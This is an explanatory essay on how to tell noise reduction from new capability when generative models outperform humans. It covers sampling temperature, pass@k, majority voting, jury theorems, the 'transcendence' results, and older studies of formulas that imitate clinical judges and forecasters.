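# Noise reduction or new capability: how to read generative model outputs that beat typical humans

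## Sampling error, ability and what counts as better than human

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, mostly things people have written, drawn or played, and then produces similar ones. The best known are the language models behind chatbots. In the first and longest stage of training, they learn only to predict the next piece of a human text, and this task doesn't reward doing better than the people who wrote it. Yet many language models score above typical people on exams, and some generative models outperform everyone whose work they learned from.

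Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether human performance limits systems that imitate humans or is just a level they pass as they improve. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, considered a model that exactly copies an equal mixture of several experts' answers. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward. Yet their own chess model, trained on human games, could outplay every player in its data once they lowered a sampling setting called temperature.

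A high score alone doesn't show how it was achieved. Suppose two students get the same mark, one because they know the syllabus but slip on every third question, and the other because they never learned half of it. Both may later reach the same higher mark, the first by slipping less and the second by learning more of the syllabus.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different answers.

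Temperature, written $T$, changes the proportions before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{1/T}}$$

Setting the temperature to $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Setting it to $T = 0.5$ squares them and rescales them to sum to 1, so options at 70%, 20% and 10% move to about 91%, 7% and 2%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 100%. The formula doesn't depend on which option is correct, so if the 70% option is wrong, a lower temperature makes the model wrong more often.

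At a low temperature, a model returns its modal answer (the one it would give most often) if answers are one token long, but it may not if they are longer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows this with a two-token example. The string "ab" has weight 0.40, while "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, so "ab" is the most likely whole answer. But "b" as a first token has a total weight of 0.50, against 0.40 for "a", so a model at near-zero temperature almost always starts with "b" and almost never writes "ab".

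Lowering the temperature can shift a model's answers as well as make them more consistent. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) describes a Gemini model that gave a date as 1875, plus or minus 5 years, at temperature one, and as 1870 every time at temperature zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to get a steadier test score, and recommends asking each question several times instead.

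### Noise and bias

When a model answers a numerical question many times, its average squared error equals the squared distance between its mean answer and the truth, plus the variance of its answers. The first term measures bias, or systematic error, and the second measures noise, or sampling error.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured both bias and noise in existing models. They kept each model fixed and reran the same question, usually at least 30 times, whereas the textbook method retrains a model many times and compares the copies. On a multiple-choice question, bias then means a tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and noise means variation among the options from run to run. When they averaged the outputs of $E$ runs of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on a set of hard science questions, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and the bias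 did not change. Averaging or voting over many runs is therefore a workable test for telling the two apart, because it shrinks the noise and leaves the bias.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. On 60 of them, it is right 70% of the time. On the other 40, it is right 10% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 80% of the time, and spreads the remaining 10% over other wrong answers. Here are four ways to score the test.

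| Measure | On the 60 | On the 40 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1: one attempt is right | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| Majority vote over very many attempts | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| pass@10: at least one of ten attempts is right | nearly 100% | 65% | 86% |
| All ten attempts are right | 3% | nearly 0% | 2% |

The same model, with the same knowledge, scores anywhere from 2% to 86%.

Pass@1 measures how often a model is right when asked once. It combines how many questions the model can answer with how reliably it answers them, and the two can't be separated from the score alone. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that is right half the time on every question with one that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The paper proposes reporting the share of questions that a model gets right at least a stated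 fraction of the time. For the model in the table, that share is 60% for any threshold above 10% and no higher than 70%.

A majority vote draws many answers and keeps the most frequent one, even if it appears in less than half of the draws. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that $K$ independent votes return the most probable answer with probability at least $1 - (n-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$, where $n$ is the number of possible answers and $\gamma$ is the most probable answer's lead over the runner-up. On the 60 questions, the right answer leads by at least 0.4. On the 40, the favourite wrong answer leads by 0.7, so the vote needs fewer draws to settle on the wrong answer there than to settle on the right answer on the 60.

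Voting therefore helps on some questions and hurts on others, so its net effect depends on the mix. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, extra votes help where the model is right more than half the time and hurt where it is right less than half the time. In the example, voting gains 18 correct answers on the 60 questions where the model's most frequent answer is right and loses 4 on the 40 where it is wrong. The model's 54 expected errors per run combine bias and noise. Bias contributes 40, one for each question where the most frequent answer is wrong. Noise adds 18 errors on the 60 questions and removes 4 on the 40, where the model sometimes gives the right answer by chance.

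Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a question with success rate $p$ it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, and the score for a test is the average over its questions. In practice evaluators run $N$ attempts, count the $C$ correct ones, and use the estimate

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The average pass@k across a test's problems is also called coverage. Users benefit from it only if they have a verifier, meaning a test or proof checker that can identify a right answer among the failures. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) notes that any nonzero chance of a right answer helps when a verifier can identify it, whereas voting requires the right answer to be the single most probable one.

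Pass@k at a large $k$ can overstate what a model is able to do, because the chance of at least one correct answer approaches 1 as attempts increase, even if the model is only guessing and is rarely right. Dragoi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and it reached a perfect score with 8,192 attempts per problem. A small $k$ can understate ability. If the example model solves a question one time in ten, it has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so about 14 of the 40 hard questions would look impossible after ten attempts.

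Temperature also changes these figures. Suppose each answer in the example is a single token and, for each of the 60 questions, all the wrong answers are the same. At $T = 0.5$, pass@1 rises from 46% to 51% and pass@10 falls from 86% to 66%. The lower temperature shifts probability towards outputs the model already favoured, which researchers call sharpening. The model hasn't learned anything, though someone who saw only pass@1 would report an improvement.

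The score also depends on which 100 questions the examiner happened to set out of all those possible. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question. For the example model, a single run has a standard error of about 5 points, with 4.0 from re-answering and 2.9 from the choice of questions (their squares add). Repeating every question many times removes the first part and leaves the second. A human average of 50% would be well within the margin of error around the model's 46%.

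### New compared with whom

Suppose a second model always answers all 100 questions correctly. On average, 54 of those answers are new compared with one attempt by the first model. The number of new answers falls to 40 compared with the first model's majority vote, about 14 compared with ten attempts, and practically none compared with a hundred. "New capability" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies a comparison source and a number of attempts. It then means correct answers that the source does not reach within that many attempts, even when its answers are combined.

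The choice of source to compare against matters as much as the number. Suppose none of the people in the training data could solve a problem because no one person knew both of the facts it needs. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, puts the facts together in one attempt out of fifty, and further training raises this to nine out of ten. The answer is a new capability compared with each of those people, but the gain over the base model is noise reduction. In the reverse case, a small base model never solves some type of integral in a thousand attempts, most students solve it with occasional slips, and a trained version solves it every time. The trained version then has a new capability compared with the base model, but is only more reliable than the students.

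*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its human sources. Skill denoising removes the sources' random mistakes. Skill selection answers each question as the person who knows that subject would, so the model beats every individual, but someone in the group already knew each answer. Only skill generalization produces answers that nobody in the group could give, by combining what different people know.

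*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) provides a measured case of noise reduction relative to an earlier model. It compares the open-weight model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after training on rewards, using roughly 500 office tasks in areas such as retail, insurance and banking support. Pass@1 rose by between 4 and 15 points depending on the area. At five attempts the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at twenty it had almost vanished. The training mostly made the model succeed more regularly at tasks it could already do, though it may also have helped with some tasks the model had never solved. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that pass@k describes one model as it stands and sets no upper limit on what further training could achieve.

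The method is hard to apply in practice when people are the comparison source. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of its last attempt, but humans, as Wang points out, cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so ten attempts by one person are not ten independent draws. Researchers usually use many people with one attempt each instead, which changes what counts as noise. A doctor who always overestimates a certain risk has a bias, but in a pool of doctors with different habits, the same overestimate is partly noise, because averaging over the pool removes some of it.

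### Four standards for "superhuman"

Cunningham sets out four standards that a claim of superhuman performance might have to meet. Write $a$ for the correct answer to a question, $h_i$ for the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people, and $E$ for the average over questions. The computer's average squared error must be no larger than the bar in the table. (Cunningham's printed formulas mix two symbols for the number of people, and the fourth takes the minimum of signed errors where it must mean the smallest error in size; the versions below repair both.)

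| Standard | The bar | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$ | 375 |
| Medium | the error of the averaged human answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i h_i)^2]$ | 25 |
| Strong | the best person's error | $\min_i E[(a-h_i)^2]$ | 225 |
| Super-strong | the error of the best person on each question | $E[\min_i (a-h_i)^2]$ | 0 |

The last column comes from a toy case with two questions, each with a true answer of 100. Ann answers 100 and 130, Ben answers 130 and 100, and Cem answers 85 twice. A machine that averages their answers gives 105 twice, for a mean squared error of 25.

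That machine always clears the weak standard when people disagree, because the squared error of their average answer is then smaller than the average of their squared errors. It meets the medium standard by definition, but only as a tie. To beat the averaged answer, it would need to draw on a larger or less noisy crowd than the one in the comparison, or do something other than reduce noise.

It also meets the strong standard here, which is the one that matches Zhang and colleagues' definition of surpassing the experts. But that depends on who is in the group. If Dee joins and says 101 both times, the best individual has an error of 1 and the average of all four people has an error of 16, so the averaging machine no longer meets the strong standard. This is why Cunningham says the medium and strong standards can't be ranked. An excellent individual may beat the crowd, or the crowd may beat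 everyone in it, depending on how far the errors cancel.

Cunningham argues that noise reduction and combined expertise can meet the first three standards, but that the fourth requires something more, such as interpolating between what different people know, better prior assumptions, or knowledge that people use but can't state. For voting, this is almost always true. A vote only returns answers that somebody gave, so it can never beat the person who did best on a given question. It can tie if the crowd backs a right answer whenever anyone has one. Averaging numbers can beat everyone, since guesses of 90 and 110 average to 100 when the true value is 100, but this exception is narrow. If two people's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their average has an expected squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.36 for the closer of the two people. With more people,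 the average's error grows relative to the closest person's.

The super-strong standard has the same flaw as pass@k at large $k$, which is that somebody in a big enough crowd will be right by luck. If a hundred people guess blindly at a question with 30 equally likely answers, at least one will be right about 97% of the time. A model that does worse than the best person on each such question may therefore still know more than anyone in the crowd. The standard is much more informative when guessing has almost no chance of working, for instance when the answer has to be a complete proof.

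## What averaging and voting can achieve in theory

A group can be right more often than any of its members if their mistakes differ. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the simplest version of this result in 1785, for a jury that picks one of two verdicts by majority. It assumes that every juror is right with the same probability $p$ and that their mistakes are independent. As the jury grows (keeping its size odd), its accuracy rises towards 100% if $p$ is above one half and falls towards zero if $p$ is below one half.

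| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time, independent | Each right 40% of the time, independent | Each right 60% of the time, sometimes copying a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 62% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The step from one judge to three explains the first two columns of results. Two extra judges change the verdict only if they both disagree with the original one. At 60% accuracy, they correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 14.4% and spoil a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6%, a net gain of 4.8 points. In general, as Liu sets out, going from $2n+1$ votes to $2n+3$ changes the accuracy by

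$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\,[p(1-p)]^{n+1}\,(2p-1).$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so the direction depends entirely on whether $p$ is above one half.

With more than two options, judges can be less accurate and still reach the right answer by voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a result by List and Goodin for plurality voting, where the most frequent answer wins even without a majority. Each judge only needs to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. For example, judges who choose the right answer 19% of the time and each of nine wrong answers 9% of the time will collectively choose the right answer if there are enough of them.

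### Judges who share their errors

Everything so far depends on the votes being independent, which is hard to ensure. A secret ballot stops judges from influencing one another, but they may still have heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such common causes correlate votes even when the judges never talk to each other.

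A standard way to model this is to let every judge copy one outside opinion leader with probability $c$ and otherwise decide alone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, finds that the correlation between any two votes is $c^2$ when the leader is exactly as accurate as the judges. Each judge is right with probability $p + c(1-p)$ when the leader is right and $p(1-c)$ when the leader is wrong.

The last column of the table uses $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.3$. Each judge is right 72% of the time when the leader is right and 42% when the leader is wrong, so a very large jury always agrees with the leader. That jury is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge, although the correlation between two votes is only 0.09. Medium-sized juries do better than huge ones because they sometimes outvote a wrong leader by luck. Accuracy still approaches 100% as the jury grows if $c$ is below one sixth,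 or a correlation of about 0.03.

Those thresholds are specific to this model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) notes that pairwise correlations alone don't determine how often a majority vote is right, even with three judges. In its own model, where the chance of being right varies smoothly from case to case, the accuracy of a three-judge majority falls steadily from $3p^2 - 2p^3$ with no correlation to $p$, the accuracy of a single judge, with full correlation. It also gives the effective number of votes as $3/(1+2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so three judges with $\rho = 0.5$ count as 1.5 independent votes.

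Shared errors also weaken unanimity as evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether it is right or wrong, and that correlated errors can make it more common for everyone to be wrong. Five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time are all wrong 1% of the time, and when they all agree, they are right 88% of the time. With the copying described above, they are all wrong 2.7% of the time, and when they all agree, they are right 82% of the time.

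The same arithmetic applies to averages of numbers. Suppose $m$ people estimate a quantity, each with bias $b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two estimates have correlation $\rho$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Only the last term shrinks as the crowd grows. With $b = 3$, $\sigma = 10$ and $\rho = 0.25$, the expected squared error is 109 for one person and 34 for a very large crowd. Most of the remaining error is shared, and averaging can't reduce it, just as it can't reduce bias.

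A single model that answers each question many times faces a similar problem. Its answers to a given question are independent, but a misleading question skews all of them. Liu shows that models with the same 75% accuracy on single answers can become more accurate, become less accurate or stay level as votes accumulate. A model that is right 75% of the time on every two-option question will approach 100%. One that is always right on three quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest will stay at 75%. One that is always right on 58% of the questions and right 40% of the time on the others will fall towards 58%.

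### Low temperature as a vote

A model trained on many people's answers can give the answer that would win a vote among them. It learns how often each answer occurs, and sampling at a low temperature then picks the most frequent one. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into four propositions about when a model can beat the experts it imitates.

They assume $k$ experts. For each input $x$, an expert picked uniformly at random supplies an output $y$, and a reward function scores it. The model has infinite data and can represent any function, so it learns the exact mixture of the experts' probabilities:

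$$\bar f(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

The paper's first proposition restates the limit from the previous section. Sampling from this mixture unchanged yields only the average of the experts' rewards, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. The mixture matches the best expert if all the experts are equally good, and otherwise does worse.

The second proposition is that the model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it beats them at temperature zero. As the temperature falls, probability moves smoothly onto the modal answer, so any lead at zero must already exist slightly above zero. Zhang and colleagues' formula for temperature differs from the usual one given earlier, but both pick the modal answer at zero. Whether a low temperature helps therefore depends on how good the experts' combined modal answers are.

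The most likely answer in a mixture of experts can be good even when each expert's most likely answer is bad. Suppose one expert plays the right chess move 45% of the time and a particular blunder 55% of the time, while another plays the right move equally often but prefers a different blunder. Because the experts prefer different blunders, an equal mixture gives the right move 45% and each blunder only 27.5%. A model that reproduces this mixture plays the right move 57% of the time at temperature $T = 0.5$ and always plays it at $T = 0$. Zhang and colleagues use a similar toy case to build intuition.

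A model can outperform even a single expert it was trained on if that expert's errors are random. In the third proposition, an expert gives an ideal answer with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks uniformly from all possible answers. Suppose there are ten answers, one of them right, and $\varepsilon = 0.9$. The expert is right 19% of the time and gives each wrong answer 9% of the time. At temperature zero, a model trained on this expert is right every time, because it always picks the most common answer. But if the expert were still right 19% of the time and gave the same wrong answer the other 81%, the model would always be wrong.

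The fourth proposition concerns experts who are good at different things. Each is perfect on one group of inputs and guesses uniformly on all the others. With five experts, equal groups and ten possible answers, every expert scores 28% overall. On any given input, one expert knows the answer and four guess, so the right answer gets 28% of the mixture and each wrong answer gets 8%. The temperature-zero model therefore scores 100%. It can beat every expert only if the test includes inputs from at least two groups, since on a single group that group's expert is already perfect.

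Uniform guessing by non-specialists is close to the best case for averaging. If the four non-specialists share a misconception instead, the wrong answer gets 80% of the mixture and the right one 20%, so lowering the temperature makes the model give the wrong answer more often.

The propositions also assume infinite data and a model with no limits on what it can represent. For the five-expert example, the voting bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* implies that 260 labels on the same input are enough for the most frequent label to be right 95% of the time. The bound is loose, so fewer labels would usually be enough, but real data often has only one per input. Most middlegame chess positions occur only once, so Zhang and colleagues' chess model had to pool moves across similar positions, which the theory doesn't cover. Limits on the model can also help, because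 a model too simple to represent its sources' noise might remove that noise at any temperature, and the first proposition would then no longer hold.

### Skill selection

Zhang and colleagues also assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every input. In real text, lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Without this assumption, a model can beat all its sources even when sampled at ordinary temperature, which involves no voting.

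Abreu and colleagues give a condition for this with two experts, $a$ and $b$. Write $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ for their expected rewards on input $x$, and $g(a|x)$ and $g(b|x)$ for the probabilities that each of them wrote the training answer to it. For the model to beat both, it must be true that

$$E\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0,$$

where $E$ averages over the test inputs. In words, each expert has to write more on the topics where they are better. The proof takes two lines. The model beats $a$ only if $E[g(b|x)(r_b - r_a)] > 0$, and it beats $b$ only if $E[g(a|x)(r_a - r_b)] > 0$. Adding the two gives the condition.

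Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, a doctor does the reverse, and a test is half law and half medicine. Both score 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, a model that copies the mixture scores 78%. If they wrote equally about everything, the model scores 60%. If each wrote only 20% of the text in their own field, the model scores 42%, worse than either of them. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories and pseudosciences as subjects where the most talkative people may be the least accurate.

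The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it adds together two requirements that must hold separately. For example, the lawyer might instead be a specialist who is right on 95% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and the doctor a generalist who is right on 90% of both. If each still writes 80% of the text in the field where they are better, the condition holds, but the model scores 86%, below the generalist's 90%.

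Selection can produce the right answer even when a shared misconception would make an equal vote wrong. Ninety-nine people may believe the same myth, but if the one expert wrote most of the text on the subject, the expert's answer dominates the training data. Selection still depends on someone having supplied the right answer.

### Skill generalization

The remaining assumption is that every test input could have appeared in training. Without it, the propositions do not apply, because a model can match the training data perfectly and still output anything on new inputs. Whether it answers them correctly depends on how it generalizes from that data.

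Abreu and colleagues analyse questions that chain two facts, such as "Who governs the city where this poet died?" A biographer knows the city and a local historian knows who governs it, but neither can answer the whole question. A model can learn to answer such questions by memorising every two-step question in its training data, or by storing single facts and looking up two in a row. Memorising the questions needs one table entry per training question. Storing single facts needs at most one entry per fact, plus some fixed overhead for chaining them.

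If the learner prefers the simplest rule that fits the data, it will chain facts whenever

$$|D| > |F| + \kappa,$$

where $|D|$ is the number of distinct two-step questions in training, $|F|$ is the number of single facts and $\kappa$ is the fixed cost. Once it chains facts, it can also answer questions whose halves come from different people. The preference for simplicity is an assumption about how the model learns, and Abreu and colleagues' trained models managed such questions only part of the time.

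Only people who know both facts in a two-step question can write it for training. Suppose three known facts lead to a city and four lead from it. One person who knows all seven can write twelve two-step questions. If one person knows the three and another knows the four, the same twelve questions exist, but neither person can write them, so none appears in training. Narrower specialists therefore leave more combinations for a model to discover, but fewer examples from which it can learn to combine facts.

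Writing out the intermediate step makes the task easier. If the model first identifies the city and then who governs it, somebody could answer the question at each step. Abreu and colleagues observe that this turns generalization into selection.

### Cunningham's five mechanisms

Cunningham earlier listed five ways an imitator can beat the people it imitates. Three correspond closely to the routes above, and the other two go beyond them.

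| Mechanism | Closest term in Abreu and colleagues | Can it give an answer no source would give? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: answering more consistently than people do | Skill denoising | Not by voting; an average can fall between the guesses |
| Specialization: answering as the relevant expert would | Skill selection | No |
| Interpolation: combining what different people know | Skill generalization | Yes |
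| Priors: starting from better assumptions about the world | None | Yes |
| Tacit knowledge: using what people know but can't explain | None | Yes |

A small example based on Cunningham's linear model shows how interpolation differs from averaging. Three unknown quantities are $w_1 = 5$, $w_2 = 2$ and $w_3 = 1$. Eva has observed that $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 8$ and $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 4$, so she can work out $w_2$. Finn has observed the same total and $w_1 + w_2 - w_3 = 6$, so he can work out $w_3$. Neither can calculate $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$. If each takes the sum they can't separate and splits it evenly between its two unknowns, Eva guesses −2 and Finn guesses −1. The true answer is 2, but any average of their guesses lies between −2 and −1. A model trained on both people's observations has three equations for three unknowns and gets exactly 2.

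This works only because Eva and Finn recorded what they had observed. Cunningham conjectures that if they had also written down guesses for every other question, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and answer −1.5. As a real example, Cunningham suggested translation between two languages when no one person speaks both, but knew of no explicit confirmation in 2023.

Better priors could help a model find a pattern that its sources had recorded without noticing. Cunningham imagines astronomical records that contain an unrecognised cycle. Whether a model's answer reflected the cycle would depend on the wording of the prompt. If asked where Venus will be in June, the model would repeat the astronomers' wrong prediction, because that is how people answer such questions, but it might follow the real cycle if asked to continue a log of observations.

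Tacit knowledge matters where people can judge something better than they can make it. Someone may reliably recognise a persuasive essay without being able to write one. A model that learns these judgements can search for the essay that would score highest, which may be better than anything the judges could write. This requires search or further training on top of imitation. Abreu and colleagues likewise say their three categories leave out what they call skill discovery.

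### What a vote cannot recover

With enough votes, majority voting settles on the model's most probable answer, so it misses the right answer whenever another answer is more probable. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this with the law of large numbers, because each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as votes accumulate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses "backfire" for cases where a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample.

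Voting can fail even when a wrong answer is only slightly more common than the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 31% of the time, and spreads the rest thinly over many others. With 100 votes, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one about 45% of the time (splitting ties evenly). With 10,000 votes, this happens about 10% of the time, and with a million, almost never, even though about 300,000 of those votes are correct. With a verifier that can recognize the right answer, a handful of samples would usually be enough to find it.

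## Studies of human judges and forecasters

Decades before language models existed, psychologists showed that a formula imitating an expert can outperform that expert. They fitted the formula, which had about a dozen numbers in it, to one expert's past judgments. The formula always gives the same case the same answer, while an expert may judge it differently when tired. Comparing the two gives an idea of how much experts lose through inconsistency.

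### A formula fitted to an expert's own judgments

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients to rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. Every patient had a clear diagnosis, so Goldberg could measure accuracy as the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses.

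Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, using the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best reproduced them. He did not use the true diagnoses to fit the formula.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
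| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate of the 29 formulas | 0.43 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Twenty-five of the 29 psychologists did worse than the formula that imitated them. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the formula still did better 72% of the time.

This was surprising because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum can't represent. Goldberg also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), who trained people on an artificial rule that was not a weighted sum. One participant's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the rule, while a weighted sum fitted to those answers had a correlation of 0.89 with it.

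The gains in the clinical study were reliable but small. Perfect consistency raised the typical psychologist's score from 0.28 to 0.31, while the best weighted sum scored 0.46. Most of the gap came from psychologists giving the test scores the wrong weights, which the formula copied. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser (1965), who warned that a formula simulating judges will reproduce any misconception they share about the evidence.

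### The lens model equation

The lens model equation separates what a judge knows from how consistently the judge applies it. In the form that Tucker gave it in 1964, it is

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

- $r_a$ is accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- $G$ is knowledge, the correlation between the formula fitted to the judge and the best formula for the outcomes.
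- $R_e$ is predictability, or how closely the best formula tracks the outcomes.
- $R_s$ is consistency, or how closely the judge's own formula tracks the judge's answers.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive if the judge makes good use of something that a weighted sum leaves out.

Suppose knowledge is 0.9, predictability is 0.7, consistency is 0.6 and $C$ is zero. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38. Replacing the judge with the fitted formula sets consistency to 1 and raises accuracy to 0.63. Perfect knowledge with consistency still at 0.6 would raise accuracy only from 0.38 to 0.42. If knowledge and consistency were both perfect, accuracy would be 0.70, the maximum the evidence allows.

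The formula loses whatever the judge knew that a weighted sum can't express. In this example, the judge would beat the formula only if $C$ were above 0.44, but $C$ averaged 0.08 in Goldberg's data.

Consistency in this equation, $R_s$, measures how well a weighted sum reproduces a judge's answers, which isn't exactly the same as the absence of noise. A judge who followed a complicated rule exactly would always give the same answer to the same case, but $R_s$ would be low because a weighted sum would reproduce those answers badly. Goldberg notes that the difference hardly matters for many clinical tasks, because a weighted sum predicts a judge's answers about as well as the judge's own earlier answers do.

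The equation also shows why fitting a formula to the average of all 29 psychologists didn't help. Averaging had already raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89, so there was less inconsistency left to remove. It had also raised knowledge from 0.68 to 0.72, because some of the psychologists' mistakes in weighting the scores cancelled out. A formula fitted to one person keeps that person's weighting mistakes, which is why the average beat the typical formula. A generative model trained on many people's work is more like the average than like one person's formula.

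Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The 2008 journal version counts 249 tasks. Researchers call replacing a judge with a formula of this kind "bootstrapping", and Karelaia and Hogarth cite Goldberg and 1971 work by Robyn Dawes for it.

Across the 259 tasks, the judges' mean accuracy was 0.55 and the expected accuracy of their formulas was 0.64. Mean predictability, the accuracy of the best formula, was 0.79. Perfect consistency would therefore close a bit more than a third of the gap between the judges and the best formula, compared with a sixth in Goldberg's study. Experts weighted the evidence no better than novices, but when Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for differences between the tasks, experts applied their weights more consistently.

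The 0.64 comes from multiplying knowledge by predictability. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only tests on new cases can establish how well the formulas perform. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier pooled analyses didn't properly correct for measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

### Bias, information and noise in forecasts

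A correlation can't detect a constant bias. A psychologist who rated every patient two steps too high would have the same accuracy in Goldberg's table as one who rated them all correctly. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) proposed the BIN model of forecasting, which does include such errors. They applied it to tournaments that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't.

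The paper explains its three terms with an example in which forecasters estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Has also seen the first toss (more information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Believes that heads comes up 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
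| Has seen an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The forecaster who saw the first toss and the one who saw an unrelated toss vary their forecasts equally, but only the former's forecasts vary with the outcome.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden quantity $Z^*$ that sums up everything relevant, and the event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression $Z$ of this quantity. Both have normal distributions, and $Z^*$ has a variance of 1. The three terms are then

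$$\text{bias} = E[Z]-E[Z^*], \qquad \text{information} = \mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*), \qquad \text{noise} = \mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*).$$

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything that bears on the event. The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who were aware of them would correct for both, and their forecasts would look just like those of unbiased, noise-free people with less information.

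Nobody can tell from one wrong forecast whether bias or noise caused it, so Satopää and colleagues estimated bias, information and noise from groups of forecasters answering between 87 and 191 questions. They used a Bayesian method, which finds the values that best account for all the forecasts and outcomes. To measure how much each one contributed to the difference in accuracy between two groups, they changed one group's bias, information and noise to the other's values one at a time and recorded how much the expected Brier score fell at each step. The result depends on the order, so they averaged over all six orders.

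The study compared three ways of getting better forecasts. The organisers randomly assigned some people to a short course in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams. They also picked out the top 2% of forecasters each year, called them superforecasters, and let them work together. The table uses forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled, and its shares are calculated from the paper's estimates.

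| Comparison | Fall in Brier score | Share from bias | Share from information | Share from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 7% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training, for teams | 12% | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 14% | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 18% | 34% | 21% | 45% |
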